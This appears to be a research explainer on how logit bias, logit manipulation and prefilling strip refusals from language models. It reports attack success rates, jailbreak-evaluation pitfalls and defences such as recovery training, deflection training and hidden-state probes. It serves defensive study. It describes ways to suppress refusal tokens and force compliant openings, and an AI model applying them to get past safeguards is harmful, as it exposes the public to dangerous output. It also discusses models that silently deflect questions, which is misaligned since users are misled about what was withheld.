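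Refusals can also fail at the end of a model's reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracks a refusal signal in the hidden states of reasoning models and finds that, in poorly aligned ones, it drops sharply as the reasoning finishes. Better-aligned models, including Microsoft's Phi and the thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3, show little or no drop.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, assume that current alignment is still shallow and try to make use of this. They train a model to assess the user's intent, write down an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. The changes from training spread across the assessment, peak near the decision and fade afterwards. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so a short run of tokens still had a large influence.

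## What have experiments found, and what harmful output can result?

The most direct measurements of logit manipulation come from Rachidy and colleagues, who studied whether extra training could protect a model while an attacker alters its logits. Under attack, models without that training gave harmful answers to about nine in ten harmful requests.

### Three small models under attack

The researchers tested three open-weight chat models, with between 3 and 7 billion parameters, on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. Each model answered the requests once with normal decoding and once with altered logits. The researchers gave each request and its answer to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which marked the answer unsafe if it detected harmful content. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers over three runs.

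| Model | Normal decoding | Altered logits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 92.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.2% | 89.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.2% | 94.7% |

The model weights and the requests were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from decoding. The standard deviation between runs was at most 2.9 percentage points. For these models, good behaviour in ordinary use did not predict behaviour under logit manipulation. Llama 2 gave no harmful answers under normal decoding and Mistral gave many, but under attack their rates of harmful answers were about two percentage points apart.

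The attack forced every answer to begin with words of agreement and lowered the scores of words associated with refusing. Lowering the scores resembles a negative logit bias, but a fixed bias can't force an opening in this way, because a value large enough to force the first word of a sentence would force the same word again at the next step. Rachidy and colleagues give no results for either part alone, so it is unclear from their figures how much suppressing refusals contributed. The figures probably overstate what someone could achieve with only a fixed bias. Studies from 2023 had already used decoding settings to get harmful answers from open-weight models, and found that a forced opening alone was sometimes not enough because the model refused afterwards.

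AdvBench is also less varied than its size suggests. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in the dataset. This repetition makes the exact percentages less reliable, but it can't explain a rise from 0% to 92.6% on the same requests.

### Newer models and prefilling

The closest evidence for more recent models concerns prefilling. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, a 2026 study for the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tested 50 open-weight models from six developers. Their main test set has 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an answer as a success only if two automated judges both rated it as substantial help.

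The best single prefilling method succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests for five of six large recent models. It succeeded less often on the sixth, the thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. When a request counted as a success if any method worked, the rate was close to 100% for nearly all the models and 75% for that version of Qwen3-Next. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

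Under the second way of counting, the attacker gets 115 attempts at each request. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 69% of requests. A rate near 100% is therefore better evidence of what a persistent attacker can get than of how often a single attempt works. The comparison with ordinary use is still fair, because the researchers also gave each model 115 attempts without prefilling. In those attempts, DeepSeek-R1 produced a harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

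A later FAR.AI test, *Security Stress Test* by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request when asked directly. With prefilling, 99.6% of attacks succeeded. Two attacks that worked only through the model's instructions succeeded 99.6% and 100% of the time, so an attacker with no control over the output would have succeeded about as often.

Prefilling, unlike a logit bias, supplies finished text, and its success depends heavily on the content of that text. In the 50-model evaluation, a generic opening of agreement succeeded on about 20% of requests on average, and openings written for the specific request succeeded much more often. A fixed bias can't supply such an opening because it favours the same tokens whatever the user asks. FAR.AI's percentages show that recent open-weight models remain sensitive to how their answers begin, but can't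 be converted into a success rate for logit bias.

The leading closed models are harder to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four frontier models reliably. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) below an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most secure of the four cost more than a hundred times as much to jailbreak as the least secure. These estimates are for breaking safeguards in general, so they don't show how any of the four models would respond to a logit bias.

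### What kinds of harm can follow

A logit bias that removes refusals can expose anything that refusal training was holding back. Souly and colleagues compared the usage policies of five companies and found six categories that all of them prohibit:

- illegal goods and services
- non-violent crimes, which include fraud
- hate, harassment and discrimination
- disinformation and deception
- violence
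- sexual content

The harmful output in FAR.AI's tests also included help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Rachidy and colleagues mention earlier work in which manipulated decoding led models to leak private data.

Accuracy matters much more for some of these categories than for others. Instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack help an attacker only if the important steps are right. A fraudulent message or an invented news story only has to be convincing. Hateful or sexual content can hurt its target even if it is badly written. Leaked personal information is most dangerous when it is correct, though a false claim about a real person can also do damage. If a manipulation makes a model less accurate, the lost accuracy therefore gives some protection against weapons and cyberattacks but very little against harassment.

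Suppressing the words used in refusals can also harm people who ask harmless questions, because many of those words also appear in warnings and admissions of doubt. Suppose a user asks about a painkiller, and there is a 60% chance that the model's next word will begin a warning about the maximum dose. A bias of -5 on that word lowers the chance to about 1%. The model may still give the warning in other words. If it doesn't, the answer can be unsafe even though every sentence in it is true, and the reader has no sign that anything is missing.

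The same bias can turn an uncertain answer into a confident one. If it makes the usual ways of writing "I don't know" unlikely, the next most likely continuation may be a guess. This harm follows from how the bias changes token probabilities, but its frequency is unknown. Rachidy and colleagues scored answers produced under attack for harmful content, and FAR.AI scored prefilled answers for harm and accuracy. A missing warning in an otherwise correct answer would not have affected any of those scores.

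### Why a missing refusal is a poor measure of harm

Many early jailbreak studies searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted it as harmful if it contained none. This method takes little compute, but it also counts nonsensical and evasive answers as harmful.

Souly and colleagues compared searching for refusal phrases with human judgement. Five people rated a total of 1,361 answers, produced with 17 jailbreak methods, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). Searching for refusal phrases overstated the average score by 0.48. Its ranking of the jailbreak methods had a correlation of -0.39 with the human ranking, so methods that ranked higher by this measure tended to rank lower according to people.

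The alternative, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal a score of zero. For any other answer, a language model rates how specific and convincing the answer is, and the score is the average of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. A vague answer therefore scores low even if it contains no refusal. StrongREJECT's scores differed from human ratings by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.58 for the phrase search.

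In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by phrase search, but only 2.7% when measured by a judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read the 50 answers selected from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

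A phrase search can also miss harm, since a model can object to a request and then fulfil it. Rachidy and colleagues give this as a reason for using an AI judge. In their tests of Mistral under normal decoding, about 93% of answers contained refusal language, but the judge, Gemini, marked 36% as unsafe, so at least 29% contained refusal language and were still marked unsafe. The totals don't show whether Mistral often added a disclaimer to harmful content or Gemini sometimes counted a refusal as harmful.

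AI judges also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on 730 answers that people had already labelled. On the harder of the two datasets, which contains no outright refusals, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time. But when it marked an answer as a successful jailbreak, the human label agreed only 64.7% of the time. This judge gives a single overall verdict, and judges that broke the decision into parts generally did better.

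Gemini also gave a single verdict in Rachidy and colleagues' study, a setup Mu did not test. If Gemini caught every harmful answer but wrongly flagged a fifth of the harmless ones, a measured rate of 92.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 91%. If it wrongly flagged half of the harmless answers, the true rate would still be about 85%. Gemini's errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise. The bigger limitation is that Gemini checked for harmful content, and an answer can contain harmful content without being useful to an attacker.

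The baseline also depends on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 AdvBench requests with no jailbreak. With one answer per request, none succeeded by any of their measures. With 100 answers per request at a common temperature setting, their StrongREJECT-style judge found a harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent or off-topic, and taking the highest of 100 scores increases the effect of the judge's errors. Even so, Llama 2's 0% in the logit manipulation study means only that harmful answers were rare, not that they were impossible.

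### How useful are the answers?

Removing a refusal gives a model no new knowledge or skill, so it can only help as much as its training allows, and models differ a lot in ability. The UK AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a company's network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, so its ability was the main limit on its usefulness to an attacker in these tests.

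Manipulation can also garble the model's writing. In one example from Rachidy and colleagues, Llama 2 was asked under attack for a false news story about a politician. It gave general advice on spreading rumours, with letters missing and words run together. Versions of the model with additional safety training made similar mistakes under the same attack, but the refusals printed in the paper from normal decoding don't have these errors. A likely cause is that some of the penalised tokens are also fragments of ordinary words, the same problem AI Dungeon had with its word bans, though Rachidy and colleagues didn't test this.

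Checking whether a harmful answer is correct takes specialist knowledge, and publishing the check could itself be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using harmless questions. They instructed or trained models to refuse mathematics or biology questions with known answers, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy before the refusal training. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost, counting only questions that the jailbroken model answers:

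tax = (original accuracy - jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. Across the eight types of attack in the study, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and it could not be predicted from an attack's success rate. The largest losses came from a method in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Fine-tuning and prompts filled with example answers largely preserved accuracy.

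None of the eight attacks altered logits. A logit bias leaves the user's question intact, as fine-tuning does, so it should avoid the harm that a distorted prompt does to the answer. But it changes the answer's wording at every step, and a long calculation could go wrong if it needs the penalised words.

Larger Llama models did not have a lower tax in that study. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for Anthropic's models. The researchers applied 28 prompt-based jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. The attacks probably explain part of the difference between the studies, since 19 of the 28 hid the request in a cipher that weaker models often failed to decode. The researchers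 also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a frontier model less capable.

This is sound advice for logit bias too, although the study didn't test it. The loss was smaller on questions that needed recall than on questions that needed reasoning, and logit bias doesn't remove anything the model can recall. But a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so a bias that garbles long instructions might hardly affect the score. Multiple-choice scores could therefore make biased output look more useful than it is.

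In the February evaluation by Struppek and colleagues, prefilling reduced a model's accuracy much more when it cut out the model's reasoning stage. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Prefilling cut out its reasoning stage, and under almost all the prefilling methods its accuracy fell by 10 to 54 percentage points. Qwen3-Next kept its reasoning stage and lost little or no accuracy under most methods. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, but they expect most of them to be, because the same models are usually right about harmless subjects. This is plausible for the general questions they asked, but they did not test highly specialised ones. They also report that the jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, but their post on that test gives no scores.

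A direct test would apply only a fixed logit bias to a current frontier model and measure how often refusals disappear, how accurate the answers that replace them are, and how many warnings disappear from harmless answers. None of these studies made any of those measurements.

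## How can a well-meant setting weaken safeguards by accident?

Most evidence about accidents with logit bias comes from developers' own tests, forum posts and research on word bans. These sources document mismatched token numbers and incomplete word bans in detail. For lost refusals, forced labels, skewed classifiers and unchecked user settings, they document at most the practices that create the risk, and the failures are inferred from how the setting works.

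### Penalties on apologetic words

A developer who wants a more confident chatbot can easily find advice to suppress apologetic words. A guide from the vendor CallSphere recommends a light bias against three such words in an agent that writes replies. All three are also common in refusals and warnings, so the bias makes refusals and warnings less likely too.

A developer's experiment from July 2026, *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words*, documents a small loss of this kind. DeepSeek V4 Flash edited eight articles twice, once with a bias of -8 on words typical of AI prose and once without. Both prompts told it to preserve every fact and qualification. The original articles contained 264 of the listed words, and the biased versions kept 180. One biased version also lost the word "appears", which turned a cautious observation into a flat assertion. One article in eight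 is too little evidence to show how often this happens, but the developer was only trying to improve the style.

A logit bias meant to change style can weaken safeguards without targeting any cautious word. Microsoft suggests adjusting the bias on full stops and other punctuation to get shorter sentences, but this could cut off a qualification at the end of a sentence.

Refusals may disappear in the same way, but this is an inference and won't always hold. In the forum thread *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, a developer tried to ban a word of apology that GPT-3.5 Turbo used in its refusals. The ban worked only on the token with a leading space. Even then, the model declined to give out a stranger's phone number, using different words.

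A longer list of penalised tokens leaves a model fewer ways to decline, and some models favour refusal by a smaller margin than others. Suppose a style table applies a bias of -5 to every token that could open a refusal. In Li and Liu's small Llama model, the typical gap in favour of refusing would fall from 12.7 logits to 7.7, so most refusals would remain. In their Qwen model, it would fall from 1.5 to -3.5, making the model more likely to begin by complying.

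The chatbot will sound more assured, as the developer wanted, and no error will appear. To find the problem, the developer has to compare answers with the bias on and off, using requests that the chatbot should decline and questions whose answers need a warning. A person or an AI judge should score the answers by meaning. Searching for stock refusal phrases is especially misleading because the bias suppresses those phrases, so a refusal worded differently would look like compliance.

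### Labels that leave no way to decline

In the forum post *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a developer describes using logit bias to make a model choose from a few fixed answers, such as yes or no. The setting also prevents the model from asking for more information, saying that none of the answers fits, or refusing.

Suppose a program asks a model whether a customer qualifies for a refund, but the message doesn't give the date of purchase. Without a bias, the model might put 97% of its probability on words that begin a request for the date, 2% on "Yes" and 1% on "No". A bias of 100 on both "Yes" and "No" removes the request for the date and keeps the ratio between the two answers, so the model answers "Yes" 67% of the time. The program has no way to distinguish this "Yes" from one based on a complete message. Similarly, a strong bias towards a product's name may make the name appear in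 answers to customers who should avoid the product.

A system with this fault never abstains, even when its input is nonsense, so developers can detect the fault by sending messages that fit none of the labels. Token probabilities may also reveal it. According to a participant in the thread *Logit_bias not working as expected*, the probabilities that OpenAI's API returns no longer reflect the bias. In the case discussed there, the answer was "B", although the model had rated the opening words of a longer reply as more likely. A low reported probability for the chosen label therefore suggests that the bias decided the answer. Adding a label such as "none" with the same bias lets the model abstain again, provided the prompt explains when to use it.

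### Token numbers from another model

The mismatch in OpenAI's own "time" example shows how easily old token numbers get attached to a newer model. A reply in *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation* played down the problem because by then all of OpenAI's models used a single vocabulary, cl100k_base. That is no longer the case. In a later thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer bans token 168394, which can't exist in cl100k_base because that vocabulary has only about 100,000 tokens.

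A misdirected bias could affect a word that refusals depend on, but this is fairly unlikely. If 50 tokens out of 200,000 matter for refusals and a table of 300 entries is applied to tokens at random, the chance of affecting at least one of the 50 is about 7%. It is more likely that a ban stops working, so the unwanted word returns and an unrelated word becomes unusually rare. A misdirected positive bias makes an unrelated word unusually common instead.

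After switching models, developers can check the setting by converting every token number back into text with the new model's tokenizer and comparing it with the intended word. AI21 made mismatches easier to notice by having developers identify tokens by their text and returning an error if a token was not in the model's vocabulary.

This comparison doesn't work for a table that software has learned from data, because no one chose the words. Cohen and colleagues found that some tokens their learned biases favoured were artefacts of rare tokens or of the dataset. These were often harmless because the model hardly ever considered them when doing mathematics. The same entries could matter on another subject, so a learned table needs to be tested again when its use changes, even if the model stays the same.

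### Token bans as a content filter

Vellum's *What is Logit Bias and how to use it* presents a token ban as a guardrail against offensive language. Its example bans "stupid" by setting a bias of -100 on the token for the word with a leading space and on the two fragments that make up the word without one. The list omits capitalised forms, so it can let them through. It also blocks both fragments in every other word that uses them, so it can block harmless words.

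Banning one spelling of a word can leave others available, as with "car" and "Car" in AI Dungeon. A participant in *Can't find this option in OpenAI playground* points out that a word may also have separate tokens for forms that start with a hyphen or an underscore. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) trained translation models to avoid listed words and found that a banned word could get through when a quotation mark in front of it changed how it split into tokens. In one example with eight banned words, four came back in another inflected form and a fifth in another spelling. Over the whole test, 34% of the banned words returned in some form, mostly in forms that an exact match would have missed. These figures don't carry over to token bans, because the models had only learned to avoid the words, but a token ban can miss the same kinds of variants.

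A ban that covers every spelling of a word can still let a model convey its meaning. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models play an Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using others on a list. With one method, which banned every token that overlapped with the beginning of a listed word or its stem, Google's Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 98.5% of the 194 cards. Eight people trying to guess the words succeeded with 38% of the descriptions written under bans during decoding, but with only 23% of those written when the models were instead told which words to avoid. A content filter would need to keep a model from conveying an idea, and the bans clearly did not do that in this small test.

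The same method blocked a lot of harmless text. One card's list included a phrase with the Italian words for "for" and "the", so the software banned 2,171 tokens, including parts of unrelated words. The average was 469 per card. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) tested how token bans affect English prose by putting -100 on the tokens of up to 8,000 overused words and phrases in Gemma 3 12B. With the full list, writing quality as judged by GPT-5 fell from 68 to 28 out of 100, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The paper's own method waits until a whole phrase has appeared, then goes back and chooses another continuation. It avoided this damage but cut generation speed by 69% to 96%.

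Word bans remove some harmful text. The 2020 study *RealToxicityPrompts* tried one on GPT-2, setting the probability of listed slurs and swear words to zero. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) added a word ban to another detoxification method in Llama 2. At the mildest setting, the share of toxic results fell from 94% to 50%, but the writing became much less fluent. Its perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model, went from 5.7 to 14.2.

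A ban may also block harmless text associated with some groups more than others. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) notes that word lists for cleaning training data also catch academic discussion and remove a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities. A ban during decoding could have a similar effect. For example, a support service that banned slurs could not repeat one that a user wanted to report.

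Odd spellings, clumsy synonyms and complaints about answers to harmless questions all suggest that a ban is filtering poorly. A proper check needs one set of prompts that tend to produce the unwanted content, with the responses scored by meaning, and another set of harmless prompts whose answers need words related to the banned ones.

### One bias table for every model call

A filter that reads finished text is independent of the main model's logit bias only if it has its own settings. Some filters are themselves language models that output their verdict as a token, such as "safe" or "unsafe". If an application applies one default bias table to every model call, the table changes those verdicts too.

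Suppose a developer sets a logit bias of -3 on "unsafe" because a cooking chatbot overuses the word, and the same setting applies to a safety classifier. If the classifier had given "unsafe" a probability of 90% for a message, it now gives it 31%. At a temperature of zero, its answer changes to "safe" for every message it had labeled unsafe with less than about 95% confidence. It still catches the most blatant messages, so a quick test with an obvious example won't reveal the problem.

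This failure is inferred, but a related one is documented in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a library that adds safety checks to chatbots. *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models* (Pouyanpi, 2025) explains that the library checks inputs and outputs by calling a model with a temperature of 0.001. OpenAI's reasoning models accept only a temperature of 1, so the calls failed with an error message, whereas a verdict skewed by logit bias would produce no error.

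The most likely sign of this problem is a change in the share of flagged messages just after someone edits the chatbot's style. Testing the classifier on labelled messages, including borderline ones, with and without the bias table would confirm it. CallSphere recommends setting a different bias for each step of an agent's work, which avoids the problem if the classifier has no bias applied.

### User settings passed on unchecked

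An application may copy its users' settings into its requests to the model, either to let them customise the output or because the code forwards every field it receives. AI Dungeon did this in a limited way by letting players choose words to ban. Users who can set logit bias directly can also favour tokens. If the application merges their table of biases with the developer's, a user's entry may overwrite a ban on the same token. This risk, too, is an inference from how the setting works.

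A logit bias setting doesn't appear in logs that contain only the conversation. A harmless test is to send "Once upon a" from an ordinary user account with a ban on " time", using the current model's number for that token. If " time" disappears from the answers, the setting has reached the model.

### A configuration review from start to finish

Suppose a recipe site moves from an older OpenAI model to an open-weight model and keeps its old bias table. Two entries, a ban on "pot" and a bias of 5 towards "microwave", come from OpenAI's help article. The staff had also put a bias of -5 on a dozen apologetic and cautious words because the old model apologised too much.

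The staff first write down each entry's intended word, the reason for the entry and the model calls that use it. They find that the table also goes to the classifier that screens users' questions, and they stop sending it there.

Next, the staff ban one common, harmless word to confirm that the new service applies the setting. In the July 2026 experiment with banned AI words, one endpoint accepted a ban of -100 but ignored it. The staff run their test at the site's normal temperature and top-p because, according to the code in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, logit bias worked on one GPT-5 chat model only at a temperature of 0 or 1 and a top-p of 1.

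They then convert the token numbers to text and find that none matches the intended word, so they look up the correct numbers and put them in a second table.

Before choosing a table, they compare actual answers. The developer who started *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?* did this with a single title. A ban on "Engine" had turned "Whispers of the Engine Guru" into "Whispers of the Wrench Wizard". The staff use four test sets:

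- 200 requests that the site should decline, such as judging from a description whether a wild mushroom is edible
- 200 harmless questions
- 100 questions that need a food-safety warning
- 100 requests for recipes, which editors rate without knowing which table produced them

| Measure | Table off | Table on, old numbers | Table on, corrected numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 94% | 93% | 75% |
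| False refusals of harmless questions | 6% | 6% | 2.5% |
| Necessary warnings included | 91% | 90% | 68% |
| Recipes of acceptable quality | 92% | 79% | 91% |

With the old token numbers, refusals and warnings barely change, but the recipes get worse because the biases apply to unrelated words. Correcting the numbers fixes the recipes but causes a more serious problem, because the penalties now apply to the cautious words they were meant for. Correct refusals fall by 19 percentage points (margin of error about 7). False refusals fall by only 3.5 points (margin of error about 4), which may be chance. A reviewer who checked only recipe quality and false refusals would have approved the corrected table.

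The staff delete the penalties on cautious words and ask for a friendly tone in the system prompt. They keep the bias towards "microwave" only for calls that write recipes, and retune its value for the new model. They replace the ban on "pot" with an instruction and have a program check the finished recipe for the word.

Instructions need testing too. In a separate part of the July 2026 experiment, the developer put a list of 93 words to avoid into the prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol. The listed words appeared once in five articles edited with the list and 11 times in five edited without it. But two of the articles edited with the list lost or changed information, while none of the others did. The recipe site's staff therefore run all four test sets again on the new configuration. They also run the version without a table twice to see how much the results vary by chance.

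## Can a model stay safe when its output probabilities are altered?

Training can make a model much harder to misuse when someone alters its output probabilities, but it can't protect a model whose user controls both the decoding and the weights. In the logit manipulation test on three small models, extra training cut the share of harmful answers from about 90% to between 9% and 35%. Other defences check the answer as the model writes it, or set how the answer begins. These work only while whoever runs the model for its users controls decoding.

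### Training a model to return to a refusal

Ordinary safety training leaves out responses with harmful openings, so Qi and colleagues made "safety recovery examples" to cover them. For each of 256 harmful instructions, they collected a refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat and a harmful answer from a jailbroken copy of the same model. Half the time, they trained the model to write the refusal from the start. The other half, they began the response with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to refuse from there.

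To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, four fifths of each training batch consisted of harmless instructions with the model's original answers. The training minimises the average of

α × [−log π(r | x, h≤k)] + (1 − α) × [−log π(y′ | x′)]

where x is a harmful instruction, h≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and r is the refusal. The harmless instruction and its answer are x′ and y′. The weight on safety, α, was 0.2.

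The table shows attack success rates on 330 harmful instructions before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Trying many sampling settings and keeping the most harmful answer | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Adding an optimised string of tokens to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The cost was small. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, the retrained model won 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

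The sampling test comes closest to logit bias, but it is a weaker attack because the researchers varied only temperature, top-k and top-p. These settings can't change which tokens rank as more probable than others, whereas a logit bias can.

The main objection to this training is that a bias applied at every step suppresses late refusals as well as early ones. Rachidy and colleagues repeated the training with the original code and data, then altered the logits. Llama 2 still gave harmful answers to 59.4% of requests, about 33 percentage points less than without the training.

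The protection also weakens further into an answer. When Zhang and colleagues prefilled 500 tokens of harmful text into a version of Google's Gemma 2 with deeper training, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original Gemma 2 almost never refused. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the retrained model's refusals after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues found that their model held up fairly well under harmless fine-tuning, but they tested it afterwards with requests that had no prefilled text. A model can apparently keep refusing at the start of an answer while losing the ability to recover partway through a harmful one.

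### Training a model to change the subject

Rachidy and colleagues assume that the attacker will succeed in suppressing refusals. Their method, Strategic Deflection, trains the model to give a harmless answer on a related subject instead of refusing.

The researchers had GPT-4o turn each of 100 harmful instructions into a harmless question on the same topic. For example, a request for ideas on stealing from a museum became a question about how museums protect their valuables. Mistral-7B-Instruct then wrote a harmless answer to the new question and a harmful answer to the original request, both starting with the same phrase of agreement. Using 34 such phrases for each instruction produced 3,400 preference examples. Each contains the harmful request, the harmless answer as the preferred one and the harmful answer as the rejected one. The researchers trained on 2,890 of these and used the rest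 to check progress.

The training method is Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For a request p, preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it minimises the average of

−log σ(β log π(y⁺ | p) − β log π(y⁻ | p)) − λ log π(y⁺ | p)

The first term rewards the model for making the harmless answer more likely than the harmful one, and β scales this comparison. The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The last term, weighted by λ, rewards the model for making the harmless answer likely in absolute terms.

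The log-probability of an answer is the log-probability of its opening plus that of the rest given the opening. Both answers have the same opening, so that part cancels in the first term's subtraction, and the comparison trains only what the model writes after it has agreed. An attacker creates the same situation by forcing an agreeable opening.

With deflection, the share of harmful answers under logit manipulation fell to 34.9% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 8.5% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 13.1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The researchers compared deflection with deeper safety training only on Llama 2, where deflection did clearly better, though about one attack in three still worked.

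The choice of training method made a large difference. Llama 3.2 still gave harmful answers to 72.6% of requests after training with DPO, compared with 8.5% after training with CPO on the same examples. DPO compares how far each answer's probability has moved from a reference model, and has no term for the absolute probability of the preferred answer. Its loss therefore improves if training makes the harmless answer 10 times less likely and the harmful one 1,000 times less likely, even though the probability may have gone to other harmful answers with different wording. CPO's last term discourages such a change, which may explain the gap. However, the researchers did not test that term separately, and they used the same training configuration for both methods, which may have suited CPO better.

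Scores on short tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by at most two percentage points, though each test had only 100 questions, so a somewhat larger loss could have gone unnoticed. Under normal decoding, the share of Llama 3.2's answers to harmful requests that contained refusal language fell from 95.8% to 85.6%. This is probably because CPO's last term also raises the probability of the agreeable opening, so the model learns to start some answers to harmful requests with agreement. The AI judge rated none of these answers as harmful.

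The test also resembled the training. The attack forced an opening similar to the 34 training phrases and supplied no harmful content, so it is unclear whether the model would still deflect after a long prefill that had begun to answer the harmful request.

### Does deflection mislead honest users?

A model can stay safe when its output probabilities are altered. Users who get a refusal know that the model won't help, so they can explain their purpose or look elsewhere. If the model instead starts by agreeing and then answers a different question, they may not realize that their question went unanswered. For example, a museum's security consultant who asks how thieves usually get past display cases might receive a general list of precautions and take it for the full answer.

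Deflection should be uncommon under normal decoding, because the retrained models still used refusal language in 86% to 98% of their answers to harmful requests. But about 14% of Llama 3.2's answers to these requests lacked such language, and all of those were rated safe, which suggests that some deflection does occur in ordinary use. Rachidy and colleagues give examples of harmless questions that the models answered properly, but they don't report how often the models deflect legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.

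The risk grows when the bias comes from a well-meaning developer. If a style setting penalises apologetic words, the model may deflect a question that sounds dangerous instead of plainly refusing it. A deflection is much better than harmful instructions, but the user doesn't know that the model has withheld anything. It would be more honest for the model to say that it is changing the subject, but the bias suppresses the words it would use to do so. An operator who wants to be open about deflection would therefore have to add the notice outside the model.

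### Checking the answer while the model writes it

Any-Depth Alignment, a method by Zhang and colleagues, has two versions and does not change the model's weights. It uses the signal of harm that appears in the model's hidden states when the software inserts the marker for the model's turn.

In the first version, called rethinking, the software pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation. It inserts the marker into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer. Rethinking needs no extra training, but it depends on how well the developer has already trained the model to refuse.

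The second version replaces the 20 tokens with a single reading of the hidden states at the inserted marker. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, then uses that reading to determine whether to stop the answer. The researchers trained a probe for each model on 30,000 conversations, sampling each conversation at 20 points.

| Gemma 2 with 500 harmful tokens prefilled | Refusal rate across four sets of requests |
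|---|---|
| No defence | 0% to 1.3% |
| Deeper safety training | 47% to 61% |
| Rethinking | 79% to 94% |
| Linear probe | 99.7% to 100% |

In the other open-weight models, the probe also stopped nearly all harmful answers after prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of Gemma 2's answers to a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. A check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, while a separate safety model took nearly half a second on a 10,000-token answer. Some harmful text can still reach the user before the next check.

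Zhang and colleagues did not test the method against logit bias in these experiments, but its design suggests that the probe would be a better choice than rethinking for a service that keeps offering logit bias. Rethinking depends on the model writing a refusal in the temporary copy. If the software applies the user's bias there too, it suppresses that refusal, so the operator would have to run the copy without the bias. The probe reads the hidden states, which a bias can't change directly.

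The main objection is that the operator must control how the model runs. The probe also needs access to hidden states, which a company building on someone else's API usually lacks. Rethinking can work without that access. With Rethinking, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time after 500 harmful tokens.

### Deciding before replying

Ma and colleagues designed ShallowDefend, the newest of these methods, for attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. A system prompt instructs the model to write a one-line assessment of the request and a one-line decision before it replies. In one version, the model can comply, refuse, or safely redirect the user.

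The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning. Software replayed the user's side of a scripted conversation, and the model wrote the replies. The model produced 16 versions of each conversation, and training made the higher-scoring versions more likely. Half of the conversations led up to a harmful request and half were harmless. Because each conversation's type was known, a simple rule could score the model. It earned 1 point if its decision in the last turn matched the type and a reply followed, and 0 otherwise. If the rule hadn't required a reply, a model could have scored well by writing decisions and never answering. In the version with safe redirection, a separate classifier scored the reply instead.

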